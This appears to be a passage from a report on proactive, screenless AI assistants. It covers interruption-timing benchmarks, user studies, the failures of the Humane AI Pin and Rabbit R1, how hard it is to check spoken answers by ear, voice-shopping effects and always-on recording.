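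*Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) restores part of Horvitz's approach. Umapathi's first model wrote out its interruptions in full, and it spoke at only 146 of the 1,058 moments when help was needed. He then trained the model to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it should speak, and compared the probability of "yes" with an adjustable threshold. This raised its score from 0.45 to 0.70 on a scale that runs up to 1. The model also needed a record of its earlier decisions. Without one, it had no information about whether it had already helped, and it interrupted every time.

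The restored dial is still weaker than LookOut's. Umapathi's probability is the chance that an annotator would have marked the moment as one for speaking, which may differ from the chance that the wearer wants to hear anything. C and B don't appear.

### The EgoProactive test

Umapathi built his system for EgoProactive, a 2026 test that Meta's researchers created. People wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses recorded themselves as they followed scripts for cooking, crafts and similar tasks. Some scripts included a deliberate mistake, such as a skipped step, followed by the correction. Each task starts with a question from the wearer, such as how to decorate a notebook cover with stickers. About every eight seconds, the software must either interrupt with advice or stay silent.

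A competition at a 2026 computer vision conference scored only the decision, using *macro-F1*. Precision is the share of a system's interruptions that came at the right moments, and recall is the share of the right moments at which it interrupted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The organisers calculate one F1 score for detecting when to interrupt and another for detecting when to stay silent. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

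In the released videos, speaking is the right choice in 54.3 per cent of the decisions. A system that always interrupts has a precision of 0.543 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.70 for interruptions. Its F1 for silences is zero, so its macro-F1 is about 0.35. A system that never interrupts gets about 0.31, so a useful system has to score well above both.

Umapathi's entry came first in the final standings of September 2026, scoring 0.7179 with only 4.54 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A rival with 27 billion parameters scored 0.7055, and the best entry with no more than two billion scored 0.6911. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a small device to make this decision. But on the videos Umapathi held back for his own testing, about 28 per cent of his system's interruptions came at moments the annotators had marked for silence.

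General-purpose models have done worse than specially trained ones or about as well, though the comparison is loose. Researchers often report the *geometric mean*, the square root of the product of the two F1 scores, which is zero for a system that always makes the same choice. On this measure, Kundu and colleagues recorded 0.57 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and zero for GPT-5.2. In October, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* that Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.65, slightly ahead of the smaller models they had trained for the job. They gave every model the correct record of what the assistant had said so far, which makes the task easier. All of these general-purpose models are smaller or older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, so the scores may understate what is now possible.

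EgoProactive also differs from the kitchen scene because the wearer has already asked for help with a known task, so the assistant only has to time its advice. Facebook's *Wearable AI Dataset (ECCV 2026)* contains no sound, so the test can't measure whether a system can follow a conversation or wait for a pause in one. Macro-F1 also doesn't distinguish a mildly annoying interruption from a disastrous one. If advice comes a second late and falls into the next chunk, it can count as two errors, a missed interruption and a false one.

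### Accurate answers and premature instructions

*Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a second benchmark, which measures something closer to what a person would experience. It uses recordings of people wearing mixed-reality headsets while following spoken instructions for tasks such as binding a notebook. In the original sessions, the wearers had to say when they were ready to go on. The benchmark tests whether a model can detect the end of a step and give the next instruction without that cue.

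In one test, models were asked every second whether a person had finished a step, and the first "yes" counted as the decision to move on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given video, answered 82.6 per cent of these questions correctly, the best result of any model. Yet it would have moved on too early, or after a mistake, in 47.9 per cent of the steps.

Both figures can be true because one wrong "yes" is enough to spoil a step. Each step had about 27 questions on average. Suppose a model answers 27 questions before a step is finished and has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly saying "yes" to each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" is 1 − 0.98²⁷, or about 42 per cent.

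Asking less often worked better. In another version, Gemini estimated how many seconds the step would take, waited that long, and then looked again. False moves fell to 11 per cent of steps, and the system saved 31.9 per cent of the time that perfect timing would have saved. A crude timer set to an expert's time plus ten seconds made false moves in 18.7 per cent of steps and saved 23.6 per cent. Many of the other systems did not clearly beat this timer.

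*Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) gives a stronger reason to compare every system with a simple timer. On Ego-MC-Bench, a test of spoken guidance for physical tasks, Chen tried a rule that ignores the video and raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step. It scored an F1 of 0.373 for detecting mistakes, while the best published system scored 0.27. The rule would be useless in practice because it never confirms a finished step in time, but its result shows that a system can get a respectable score on such a test without responding to anything in the video.

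To fix this, Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, one with a step finished and one with it unfinished. Both moments were equally long after the step began, so the model couldn't use elapsed time to tell them apart and had to use the picture. It then ranked the finished step above the unfinished one in at least 90 per cent of new pairs, and false alarms fell from 18 to 7 per cent of checks.

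### A sixteen-hour day

All these tests record people during a task, when guidance is often useful. An ambient assistant also runs while its owner eats, reads or looks out of the window. The following figures are only illustrative.

An assistant that decides every eight seconds whether to intervene makes 7,200 decisions in sixteen waking hours. Suppose that help is needed at 20 of those moments, and that the assistant catches 16 of them but wrongly interrupts at only 1 per cent of the other 7,180. It would make about 72 unwanted interruptions, or between four and five an hour, and 16 of its 88 interventions, or 18 per cent, would be wanted.

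Even a 1 per cent error rate is too high here, because moments that need nothing outnumber the rest by 359 to one. This is an example of the *base-rate problem*, in which even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections because the thing a system looks for is rare. With C = 3 and B = 1, the day brings 16 units of benefit and 216 of harm. To break even while still catching 16 needs, the system could make at most five unwanted interruptions, an error rate of about 0.07 per cent.

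The base rate also affects how to read a model's confidence. Suppose a model trained on EgoProactive correctly gives a moment a 75 per cent chance of meriting speech, or odds of three to one. Speech is appropriate slightly more often than silence in its training videos, but in the sixteen-hour day the starting odds are about 427 times lower. If the same evidence were equally strong there, the odds would be 3/427, a probability of about 0.7 per cent. An assistant that still spoke whenever the model's original estimate reached 0.75 would therefore make many bad interruptions.

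Over a real day, an assistant might make fewer needless interruptions than this suggests. Errors tend to cluster, so an assistant that remembers having just spoken can avoid repeating itself. It could also use a much higher threshold for speaking when no task is under way, and developers could retrain it on recordings of uneventful days. But they would need many recordings, because a test with 500 quiet moments can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.07 per cent.

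### Why "fine" is weak evidence

A system can learn from users instead of annotators by counting accepted suggestions as successes and dismissed ones as failures. LookOut's successors have far more of this data than Horvitz did, but it doesn't measure B or C.

B is the difference between what happens with help and what would have happened without it, but an acceptance shows only what happened with help. Suppose an assistant offers 100 reminders and people accept 60, including 50 for things they would have remembered anyway. The acceptance rate is 60 per cent, but the reminders made a difference in at most 10 cases. A system that learns from acceptances may therefore come to suggest things people were about to do, since those suggestions are the easiest to accept. People also say yes without really listening, as the man in the kitchen may have done when he said "fine".

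Dismissals are just as ambiguous. LookOut accepted both "not now" and "go away" as refusals, although someone who says "not now" may want the help in ten minutes. A person might also dismiss a reminder because it has already reminded them. When an assistant wrongly stays silent, the user has nothing to accept or dismiss, so the log doesn't record the missed need.

Horvitz's LookOut system could partly learn from needs it had failed to notice. It tracked what people did after reading an email, and if they opened the calendar within a set time, it stored the message as one that called for scheduling. However, opening the calendar shows only that someone wanted to use it, and the method works only when the later action takes place on the computer. A smart speaker, for example, can't easily detect that someone has phoned their dentist from the car.

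A developer could better measure the benefit of suggestions by withholding a random fifth of them and checking whether people then missed more appointments or made more mistakes. The burden of interruptions is harder to measure this way, since the most direct method is to ask people whether they minded, which interrupts them again.

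## How well do these assistants work in use?

An assistant can save time but annoy people, or be pleasant to use but often wrong, so it helps to measure speed, errors, effort, disruption and willingness to keep using it separately. Few trials test assistants that are constantly sensing, screenless and proactive, partly because, as Yuan and colleagues note, most AI systems still respond only to requests.

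### Camera glasses linked to an agent

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects Ray-Ban Meta glasses to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use email, a calendar and a web browser. A Google Gemini model receives the wearer's speech and about one camera frame per second, passes any task to the agent, and speaks the result. For example, someone holding a book can ask the system to put a copy in their Amazon basket. VisionClaw is ambient and screenless, but it acts only on request, so the results concern constant availability rather than proactivity.

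In a laboratory, 12 people did four kinds of task. They made a note of what was on a printed receipt, drafted an email to the author of a printed paper, looked up a book's rating and controlled a smart light bulb. Each person used three set-ups: VisionClaw, the same glasses without the agent, and the agent on a phone without a camera. With the glasses alone, people had to finish the task themselves on a phone. With the phone agent, they had to describe the receipt or book in front of them.

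People worked 13 to 37 per cent faster with VisionClaw, depending on the comparison, but the only statistically significant differences in speed were in comparisons with the glasses without an agent. The phone agent was also unusually limited because it could not use a camera, whereas anyone with a real phone can photograph a receipt. The experiment is good evidence that an agent should be able to see what its user is talking about, but much weaker evidence for removing the screen.

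Attempts failed least often when people did the last step by hand. Of 48 attempts with each set-up, 41 succeeded with VisionClaw, 43 with the phone agent and 47 with the glasses alone. These differences were not statistically significant, though 12 people are too few to rule out a real one. Five of VisionClaw's seven failures involved the receipts, whose small print the system often misread. It compresses each camera frame heavily to save bandwidth and money. A stronger model would probably read receipts better, but it couldn't recover digits blurred by the compression.

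People reported less mental demand, time pressure and frustration with VisionClaw than with either alternative. They did not rate it as clearly more reliable or trustworthy, and one said that "you will always have to double check".

Four of the researchers also wore the glasses in daily life, making 555 requests over 55 person-days. Only 39 per cent of the requests used the camera. Many of the rest were chores that a phone and earphones could also handle, such as sorting email while brushing one's teeth. A few requests needed constant sensing. One wearer asked about a printed paper that had already moved out of view, and the system used an earlier frame. Another realised partway through a casual conversation that it was worth keeping, and asked the system to save what had already been said.

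The median reply took 12.2 seconds. The wearers minded the wait less than they would have on a phone, because they could carry on with what they were doing. But they wanted a screen before buying anything or emailing someone important, and they sometimes couldn't tell whether a task was running or had failed. One called the experience a "lottery", since there was no menu or similar guide to which requests would work. The four wearers had also built the system, so they knew how to phrase requests and probably forgave more failures than a customer would.

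### Cooking without sight

AROMA, a cooking assistant for blind and low-vision people, speaks up without being asked. *AROMA* (Ning, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with eight people, who each made pizza, tacos or miso soup from a video recipe. A phone strapped to the cook's chest filmed the worktop. Every two seconds, the software compared the scene with the recipe and gave a spoken warning if something seemed wrong. The cooks could also ask questions.

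Some warnings were useful, such as one that stopped a participant from adding the miso paste before the tofu. But AROMA also prompted another participant to do a cutting step they had skipped because it was difficult. A forgotten step and a deliberately skipped one look the same on camera. The software could ask, but a cook who changes recipes freely would then face a lot of questions. The warnings also lagged, and one person complained that AROMA confirmed a step five seconds after they had done it.

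The cooks asked 83 questions, not counting follow-ups, and 56 of the first answers (67 per cent) were both relevant and free of factual errors. Ning and colleagues did not calculate an equivalent figure for the unprompted warnings. Participants rated the warnings 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness, below the 6.0 they gave to asking questions.

Most of the cooks liked the system despite its error rate of one in three. One reason may be that they had other ways to check. A blind professional chef kept ingredients in bowls of different shapes and could identify them by touch if the computer had no answer. The study had no comparison condition, so it doesn't show whether people cooked better with AROMA than with the video alone. For safety, it excluded heat and sharp knives, where a five-second delay matters most.

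### Proactive help against help on request

Other researchers have compared proactive assistants directly with ones that wait for a request. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to a screenless product, an assistant that whispers one to three words into a person's ear during a conversation. Fifteen people spent a few minutes reading about a topic, such as quantum mechanics or the life of an invented person, then answered questions about it in conversation. They did this with no help, with the whispering assistant, and with GPT-4o on request, usually through a web page.

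*Sensible Agent* (2025) describes a headset that shows or speaks suggestions, which the wearer can accept with a nod. In staged scenes such as choosing from a menu, ten people compared it with a voice assistant that they had to prompt.

The remaining three studies are about programming and use ordinary screens. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 people each tried one on-request assistant and two proactive ones. *Need Help?* (2024) compares three proactive assistants with an ordinary chatbot among 65 students. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days as they did their own work.

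| Study | Output | Speed (proactive against on request) | Success | Disruption or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | In the ear | 4.9 s to start answering, against 13.4 s | 86.7% correct, against 88.9% | Disruption 2.4 out of 5, against 4.7 |
| *Sensible Agent* | Headset display and sound | 28.5 s per exchange, against 16.4 s | No figure | Liking 6.0 out of 7, against 3.8 |
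| *Assistance or Disruption?* | Screen | No significant difference in task time | 50 of 54 tasks finished overall | Disruption 3.8 and 4.6 out of 7, against 1.6 |
| *Need Help?* | Screen | Same fixed time for everyone | About 12–18% more tests passed | 47–90% preferred the proactive version |
| Kuo and colleagues | Screen | 45 s to take in a suggestion, against 101 s | No figure | Depended on timing |

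The results for speed conflict partly because the researchers timed different things. A whisper can arrive before the wearer has worked out what to ask. The headset was slower because people first had to confirm its suggestion. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, programmers spent about 19 seconds taking in each response from the proactive assistants, compared with 34.5 seconds for a response they had asked for, but they did not finish the whole task any sooner. The shorter reading times could mean that the suggestions fitted the work better or that people read them less carefully.

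In Chen and colleagues' study, having an assistant affected accuracy far more than whether the assistant or the user started the exchange. Participants answered only 37 per cent of the questions correctly without an assistant, and did about equally well with one that offered help unprompted and one that waited to be asked. In *Need Help?*, students produced better code with proactive assistants than with an ordinary chatbot, but only the proactive assistants could see the students' code, so some or all of the gain may have come from that access. A fairer comparison would have used a chatbot that could also see the code but waited for a question.

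*Sensible Agent* reports the largest saving in effort. Wearers rated mental demand at 21 out of 100 when the assistant offered suggestions, against 65 when they had to ask. However, an experimenter triggered each suggestion once the wearer was ready, so the result shows the saving with good timing, which is the hardest part to achieve in real systems.

### When is an interruption worse than a question?

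In Chen and colleagues' study, proactive help was less disruptive than help on request, while the programmers found it more disruptive. The difference makes sense because asking for help interrupts a conversation more than it interrupts programming. A person in a conversation has to turn away and type, or speak to a machine in front of someone else, while a programmer is already typing. The whispers also averaged fewer than two words, while the programming assistants wrote messages and changed code.

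The case for proactive speech is therefore strongest when a person is talking to someone, provided that the speech is brief and private. If the assistant said "Friday, 9:30" through an earpiece, the neighbour in the kitchen might not notice.

The test was also an easy one for the whispering assistant, because wearers had just heard a hard question with a definite answer and obviously needed help. Every participant did the round without help first, so practice may account for a little of the improvement. When Chen and colleagues ran the assistant on recordings of mock interviews, it spoke at about 6 per cent of turns, compared with roughly 15 per cent in the artificial dialogues written for the project. The lower rate is encouraging, but a language model also rated the assistant's contributions somewhat lower in the interviews.

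In *Assistance or Disruption?*, timing mattered a great deal to the programmers. The assistants' designers had expected a pause in typing to be a good moment to step in, but participants said they often stopped typing because they were thinking hard. A kitchen assistant that waits for silence could make the same mistake, since people also fall silent while they work out what to say.

Kuo and colleagues had a better signal for when to make a suggestion, because developers "commit" their code, saving it to the project's history, when they finish a piece of work. The assistant made 229 suggestions, about three per developer per day. Developers engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions that came just after a commit, but dismissed 62 per cent of those that came after they had rejected an edit by the AI. Homes have few events that mark the end of a task as clearly as a commit does, though putting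 down a phone or closing the front door might come close.

An assistant can also improve people's work and still put them off. One version in *Need Help?* could offer suggestions after 5 seconds instead of 20, and showed up to five at a time instead of three. Students using it passed about 12 per cent more tests than with the ordinary chatbot, a gain similar to that from one of the two less intrusive versions. But 47 per cent preferred it to the chatbot, compared with 80 and 90 per cent for the less intrusive versions. If they had been customers, many would presumably have switched it off and lost the benefit.

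*ProAgent* (2025) adds two complaints from 20 people who tried a proactive assistant in everyday situations. They didn't want it to speak merely because something relevant was in view. They also found a rival system less useful when it asked whether they needed help instead of giving them the information. Horvitz's calculation treats asking as a compromise that demands little of the user, but "Do you need help with your calendar?" takes some of the listener's attention and gives him no information. "The dentist is at 12:15 on Thursday" is about as short and is useful even if he never replies.

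When asked, people do not favour removing the display. In the user study for *Pro²Assist*, which guides people through tasks with augmented-reality glasses, 60 per cent of 20 participants preferred text on the lens. They had just used a system built around such text, which may have influenced them. *Sensible Agent* describes a survey in which 40 people imagined themselves in everyday scenes. Sound and vision together was the most popular choice, at 38 per cent, and people tended to choose vision alone in restaurants and museums.

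### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

Two AI devices of a new kind went on sale before most of this research existed. Humane, a start-up founded by former Apple employees, released its AI Pin in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The pin clipped to a shirt and had a camera, a microphone, a speaker and its own mobile connection. It had no ordinary screen but could project green text onto the wearer's palm. It listened when the wearer touched it, so it was mostly reactive.

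Reviewers found Humane's AI Pin answered slowly, got facts wrong, ran hot and needed frequent battery changes. The projected text was hard to read in daylight, and at launch the pin couldn't set a timer. Marques Brownlee, a popular YouTube reviewer, titled his video *The Worst Product I've Ever Reviewed... For Now* (2024). In June 2024 Humane told owners to stop using the charging case because its battery might catch fire. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that August that returns were outpacing sales. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy Humane's software and patents and take on much of its staff for $116 million. The deal excluded the pin business. At the end of that month, Humane switched off the servers the pins depended on.

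The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld, also came out in April 2024. Its maker promised that it would operate apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only four services, including Uber and Spotify. Reviewers reported failed orders, wrong answers and a battery that ran down within hours. Brownlee called it "barely reviewable" because so much was unfinished. Mishaal Rahman, a journalist at Android Authority, then got its software running on an ordinary phone. Rabbit replied that the R1 also relied on its cloud services and a customised operating system, but many buyers probably wondered why they needed a separate device.

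The R1 had a touchscreen, and users had to press a button before speaking. Its failure is therefore evidence about early agents, but almost none about screenless or proactive design. The Pin is a better test of screenless design, but neither device tested a proactive assistant.

### Was it the idea or the engineering?

Many of the problems were engineering problems. The Pin fit a mobile radio, a camera, a processor and a projector into a device light enough to hang from a shirt, which made heat and short battery life hard to avoid. Ray-Ban Meta glasses use the owner's phone for their mobile connection. They are also sunglasses, headphones and a camera, so an owner who stops using the assistant still has a reason to wear them. Agents such as Muse need no new hardware and can show their work on a screen. These choices may help explain why the glasses and the agents both have millions of users.

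Better models have fixed a good part of the R1's problem. VisionClaw operated websites and other software in response to speech, as Rabbit had promised the R1 would. In the researchers' daily use, 29 per cent of requests took four or more steps with such tools, and one took 27. VisionClaw's Gemini model is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a version using one of those would probably make fewer mistakes.

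Batteries have not improved nearly as fast. VisionClaw has a sound-only mode partly because continuous video drains the glasses' battery, and Liu and colleagues still list battery life, long waits and unreliable execution among its problems. More capable models may even lengthen some waits, because people will give them longer tasks.

Better engineering would not have made the Pin a good replacement for the phone, because people use phones to look at maps, photographs and lists of restaurants, and spoken descriptions are a poor substitute for these. A wearable that leaves such things to the phone can be much simpler and has to be good only at what speech does well. On this reading, the Pin's failure is strong evidence against a screenless replacement for the phone but only weak evidence against a screenless companion to it.

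### Months of use in ordinary homes

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two. The developers in Kuo and colleagues' study had five days, and the VisionClaw wearer with the most experience had 19 days of use. The participants were mostly young, technically confident or employed by the organisation running the study. They usually took part alone, whereas a kitchen speaker is shared by children, guests and couples who disagree about how much it should talk. Novelty is also a problem, since 90 per cent of *ProAgent*'s participants had never used a proactive assistant.

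A one-hour test would miss the effects of longer use, which could make the results better or worse. A joke or reminder that users like on the first day may irritate them after several weeks. But VisionClaw became more useful as it collected notes and gained access to more accounts. Its wearers began with questions about news and weather, and within weeks were asking for briefings that combined their calendar, email and earlier notes.

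*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) calls for research on whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while doing something else. Some mistakes take a long time to notice. If the assistant moves a dentist appointment to the wrong Friday, the user may not find out until they arrive at the dentist's office.

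## What can a user not check by ear?

If an assistant moves a dentist appointment to the wrong Friday, the user has one chance to hear the mistake, in the few seconds it takes the assistant to say the new date. A noise such as a kettle could drown out the date. With a screen, the user could check it again later, once a visitor has left, for example.

Speech arrives one word at a time, at a pace the listener doesn't set, and then disappears. Listeners can't skim it for the part that matters, and it competes with every other sound in the room, including any conversation they're having. These problems come from the missing screen, so a screenless assistant that sensed nothing and only answered questions would have them too, although its users would at least be ready to listen after asking.

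### Five flights

Suppose the man asks for flights to Lisbon, and the assistant finds five and describes each in 40 words. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2024) gives the speed of audiobooks as 140 to 180 words a minute, and estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238. The 200 words would take 80 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute, and 50 seconds to read at 240.

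A faster voice could close that gap. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, had the same people read and listen to matched texts. Listening comprehension held up at 270 words a minute, almost exactly the participants' average reading speed, but fell steeply at 315. At 270 words a minute, the list of flights would take 44 seconds to hear.

The page has a much bigger advantage when the man comes to choose a flight. Suppose the second flight costs $140 plus $45 for a suitcase, while the fourth costs $170 with a suitcase included. The fourth is $15 cheaper for anyone with a suitcase, but to notice this he has to remember two numbers from the second flight while the assistant describes the third. On a page he can look back in perhaps two seconds, but by ear he has to ask for both flights again, at 16 seconds each. Three comparisons like that take 96 seconds,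 longer than the original list.

Omissions are even harder to catch. If the assistant has no suitcase price for the fifth flight, a table shows an empty cell, but a listener can't tell whether the price is missing or there is no fee.

Part of the problem may be that spoken options come one at a time. *Presenting options simultaneously helps people make more optimal decisions* (2017) reports that people more often picked an option that beat the others outright when they got all the options together than when they got them one after another. The researchers doubted that memory was the reason and suggested that the difference came from how deeply people thought about the choice. If they are right, reading the flights out again more slowly would not fully make up for the lack of a list.

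### What people choose when they listen

Voice shopping provides the most direct evidence. *Not-so Easy Listening* (Munz and Morwitz, 2020) reports fifteen experiments comparing people who heard about products with people who read the same information. The listeners had more trouble telling the options apart, and they were more likely both to choose the recommended item and to put off choosing. The paper attributes both reactions to the difficulty of comparing things by ear, which puts a greater burden on working memory. Putting off the choice seems the healthier reaction, because a person who does that has probably noticed the difficulty.

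In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes further studies by the pair, with more than 4,000 participants in all. In one, people tried to reorder snack bars that were unavailable and were offered a substitute with bigger bars, better nutrition and higher ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to.

*Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) found in experiments that people who shopped by voice were keener on the better and more expensive option, which at first seems to be the opposite result.

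| Costlier option | Chosen by voice | Chosen on a web page |
|---|---|---|
| A snack with a coffee, for real money | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| A stadium seat with a better view | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Two-day delivery of an iPad | 51.9% | 23.2% |
| A luxury box of chocolates | 51.5% | 35.0% |
| Faster delivery of headphones | 34.3% | 22.2% |

The coffee result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the size of the effect varies widely. The iPad experiment also included a text chatbot that followed the same script as the voice assistant. Only 23.8 per cent of the chatbot's users paid for the faster delivery, so the difference came from the voice rather than the conversation.

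The chocolate experiment suggests how to reconcile these results with those for the snack bars. When questioned afterwards, listeners remembered prices less well than readers, averaging 1.35 correct answers compared with 2.47, but both groups averaged 1.51 on flavours. "Luxury" and "two-day delivery" sound attractive without any comparison, but a price means little until people compare it with another. With the snack bars, much of the advantage lay in figures that people had to compare with a product they remembered.

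Paying $9 more for quick delivery may be reasonable for someone who wants the iPad by Saturday, but a buyer who can't recall the prices will struggle to judge whether the deal was worth it.

In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, which had only 115 participants, 62.9 per cent of people who talked to a voice assistant chose faster delivery, compared with 39.5 per cent of those who heard the same script from a human caller. The researchers think this is because people find talking to machines stiff and tiring. Their assistants followed fixed scripts, so a fluent modern one might have a smaller effect, although in an unpublished study the researchers found a stronger effect among people with more experience of voice assistants.

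*The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023), by a separate team, supports the finding about recommendations. It reports five experiments with 6,103 adults, who followed recommendations they heard more often than ones they read. Whether the voice was human or automated made no difference. Part of the reason was that a spoken message vanishes, which creates a sense of urgency. Participants chose right after listening, and Stanford's business school notes that they might have chosen differently with more time. An assistant that ends with "Shall I book it?" gives users little time to decide, which matters even more if a seller has paid to be mentioned first.

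### Catching a mistake by ear

Shoppers at least know they are making a choice. The man in the kitchen only had to notice whether one short sentence was wrong, which sounds much easier.

In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) tested whether 48 people could detect transcription errors by ear. Each participant read sentences of five to ten words aloud, heard a computer voice read back Google's transcription, and judged whether the two matched. "I do recommend your book", for example, might come back as "I really do command your book group". When the voice spoke at normal speed, 80 per cent of the judgements were correct.

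Participants did much worse at finding the mistakes. Across all versions of the test, they located 49 per cent of the mistakes, and only 2 per cent of the words that the software had added. Yet 94 per cent said that errors were easy to identify at normal speed.

The conditions also made errors easier to catch. People had spoken the sentence seconds earlier, knew it might come back wrong and had nothing else to do. The man in the kitchen was talking to his neighbour, and after months without a mistake he may listen even less carefully. He can also check only what he already knows. He might notice "Tuesday" where he had said "Thursday", but not that the assistant had overlooked a free slot at the dentist's.

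### What one sentence leaves out

An assistant might confirm a change in nine words: "Your dentist appointment is now on Friday at 9:30." A fuller report might be: "I moved your dentist appointment from Thursday at 12:15 to Friday at 9:30 because I heard you say the school closes at noon, though I'm not sure you said Thursday. There was also a slot on Thursday at four. Moving the appointment cost twenty dollars, and your March check-up is now in May."

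At 150 words a minute, that takes 21 seconds. Few people would want to hold up their conversation that long for a dentist, so a sensible designer would cut it. Krikon, Murdock and Avula, Amazon researchers who studied voice shopping with 24 people, recommend choosing the single most effective piece of information because people are able and willing to absorb so little by ear.

Each omission keeps the man from checking something different. If the assistant doesn't give its source, he doesn't know that it relied on a remark over coffee rather than an email from the school. If it doesn't mention its doubt about the day, he has little reason to confirm the day. He can't choose the four o'clock slot if he never hears about it, and he may not learn of the fee and the later check-up until the bill comes. A screen can also show nine words first, but the user can tap to see the rest.

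Developers also have trouble finding out what listeners missed. An eye tracker can record whether a reader looked at a warning, but researchers lack comparably precise instruments for audio, according to *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, 2024).

Developers also can't assume that people will like hearing the answers they like reading. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 pairs of chatbot answers and had about nine people read and rate each answer and about nine others rate a spoken version. The two groups preferred the same answer in 53 pairs, about what chance would produce. Listeners took an average of 136 seconds per pair, and readers took 79. The groups agreed more often where people had clearer preferences. The chatbots had also written every answer to be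 read, so answers written to be spoken might do better. Still, a company that trains a talking assistant on people's ratings of text may not be training it to give the answers listeners prefer.

### Saying less and leaving more to guesswork

Speaking to an assistant also has drawbacks. In *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for at least six hours a day for a week. The wearers avoided talking to the glasses in places such as libraries, lectures and offices, even when they wanted help, and they got tired of repeating "Hey Meta".

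The researchers then built an assistant that needs less speech. At a bus stop, a person can ask "When does the next M11 bus arrive?", say only "bus?", or press a button and say nothing. The software works out the rest from the place, the time, the camera image and the person's earlier requests. It still responds only when prompted, but it relies on a stored history of what people asked and where.

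Eighteen people tried the assistant in a laboratory. It answered 95.4 per cent of full requests successfully, 86.7 per cent of shortened ones and 83.3 per cent of silent ones, so shortened and silent requests failed roughly three times as often as full ones. But shortened requests used about half as many words, and people rated the mental demand of a memory task at 25 out of 100 instead of 48. Silent requests tended to fail when more than one earlier request fitted the scene. One participant found silent requests the hardest because there was no way to steer them.

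Another 13 people used a phone version in public for a week. They rated the difficulty of speaking full requests aloud at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for shortened or silent requests. A few more wrong guesses may well be acceptable for people who would otherwise not ask at all.

However, both versions had a display. When a request was unclear, the software could show its guess and the reason for it, with "yes" and "no" buttons. Through an earpiece, "eleven minutes" sounds the same whichever bus the software looked up. A screenless version would do better to include its guess in the answer, as in "The next M11 is in eleven minutes". This takes only a second or two longer and gives the listener a chance to catch a mistake.

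### Follow-up questions, beeps and a linked phone

Designers can make up for some of these losses, for example by having the assistant do the comparing for the listener. Munz reports that listeners coped better when an offer stated that a product had ten more grams of protein than their previous choice. For the flights, the assistant could say that, with a suitcase, the fourth is $15 cheaper than the second. This helps, but the man then has to trust the software to have picked the comparison that matters to him.

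Follow-up questions may be the best reply to the flight example, but they help only if the man suspects there is something to ask about. He can ask "Which is cheapest with a suitcase?" in two seconds, and a modern assistant can answer faster than most people could work it out from a table. But he won't think to ask about a cancellation fee if he doesn't know there is one.

The evidence for warning sounds is less encouraging. Nowrin and Vertanen played a one-second beep before sentences the software had recognised with low confidence. People then judged 79 per cent of sentences correctly, no better than without the beep. When the voice instead slowed down only for the low-confidence sentences, accuracy was 85 per cent. This was a statistically significant improvement over slowing every sentence (76 per cent), but not over normal speech. Sounds might work better for simpler messages, such as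 one tone for "done" and another for "waiting for your answer".

Vibration is more private than a beep and still works on a noisy street. A pendant could use one pattern for changes that its owner can undo and another for changes that are final. But people can learn only so many patterns, and they can't tell from a buzz what went wrong. Vibration is also no use in a speaker across the room.

A linked phone can show nearly everything that speech leaves out, including the reason for the change and the fee. But this helps only if the man picks up his phone, and the speaker was supposed to spare him that and the distraction of the football news.

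### When listening is better

Speech is still the better choice for drivers, cooks and many blind people. It also loses very little when the answer is a single fact that needs no comparison, such as how many minutes until a bus arrives.

Blind people don't seem to be much better than sighted people at checking speech. Nowrin and Vertanen cite a study in which blind users identified 42 per cent of recognition errors and sighted users 38 per cent, with no significant difference, although the blind users had far more practice with computer voices. Many blind people do have an advantage in the screen readers they use on phones and computers, which speak written text aloud and let the listener go back a line, repeat one word or have a name spelled out. A kitchen speaker could do the same if it kept the full text of each answer and let its owner move through it by voice.

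## What does an always-on assistant record, and about whom?

A speaker that saves the text of its answers for its owner to check also saves a record of life in the owner's kitchen. The risks of that record come mainly from constant sensing, and a device with a large display would collect just as much. Offering help unasked adds to these risks, because the software has to analyse speech that nobody addressed to it. The lack of a screen matters less, though it removes the easiest place to show people what the device has kept.

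### One remark, from microphone to deletion

Suppose the neighbour mentions over the same coffee that he is having a biopsy on Monday and hasn't told his children. The microphones turn his voice into a stream of numbers, typically about 32 kilobytes a second, and a small temporary store called a buffer holds the last few seconds. In a classic smart speaker, the remark normally goes no further, because it contains no wake word and new sound soon replaces it. That speaker is always listening for a trigger, while a pendant that saves the whole day's sound is always recording.

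A proactive speaker falls between these extremes. Its broader filter lets the neighbour's remark through because a hospital visit on Monday sounds like a plan. Not saying "Alexa" doesn't protect him here, since he can't avoid every remark that software might classify as useful.

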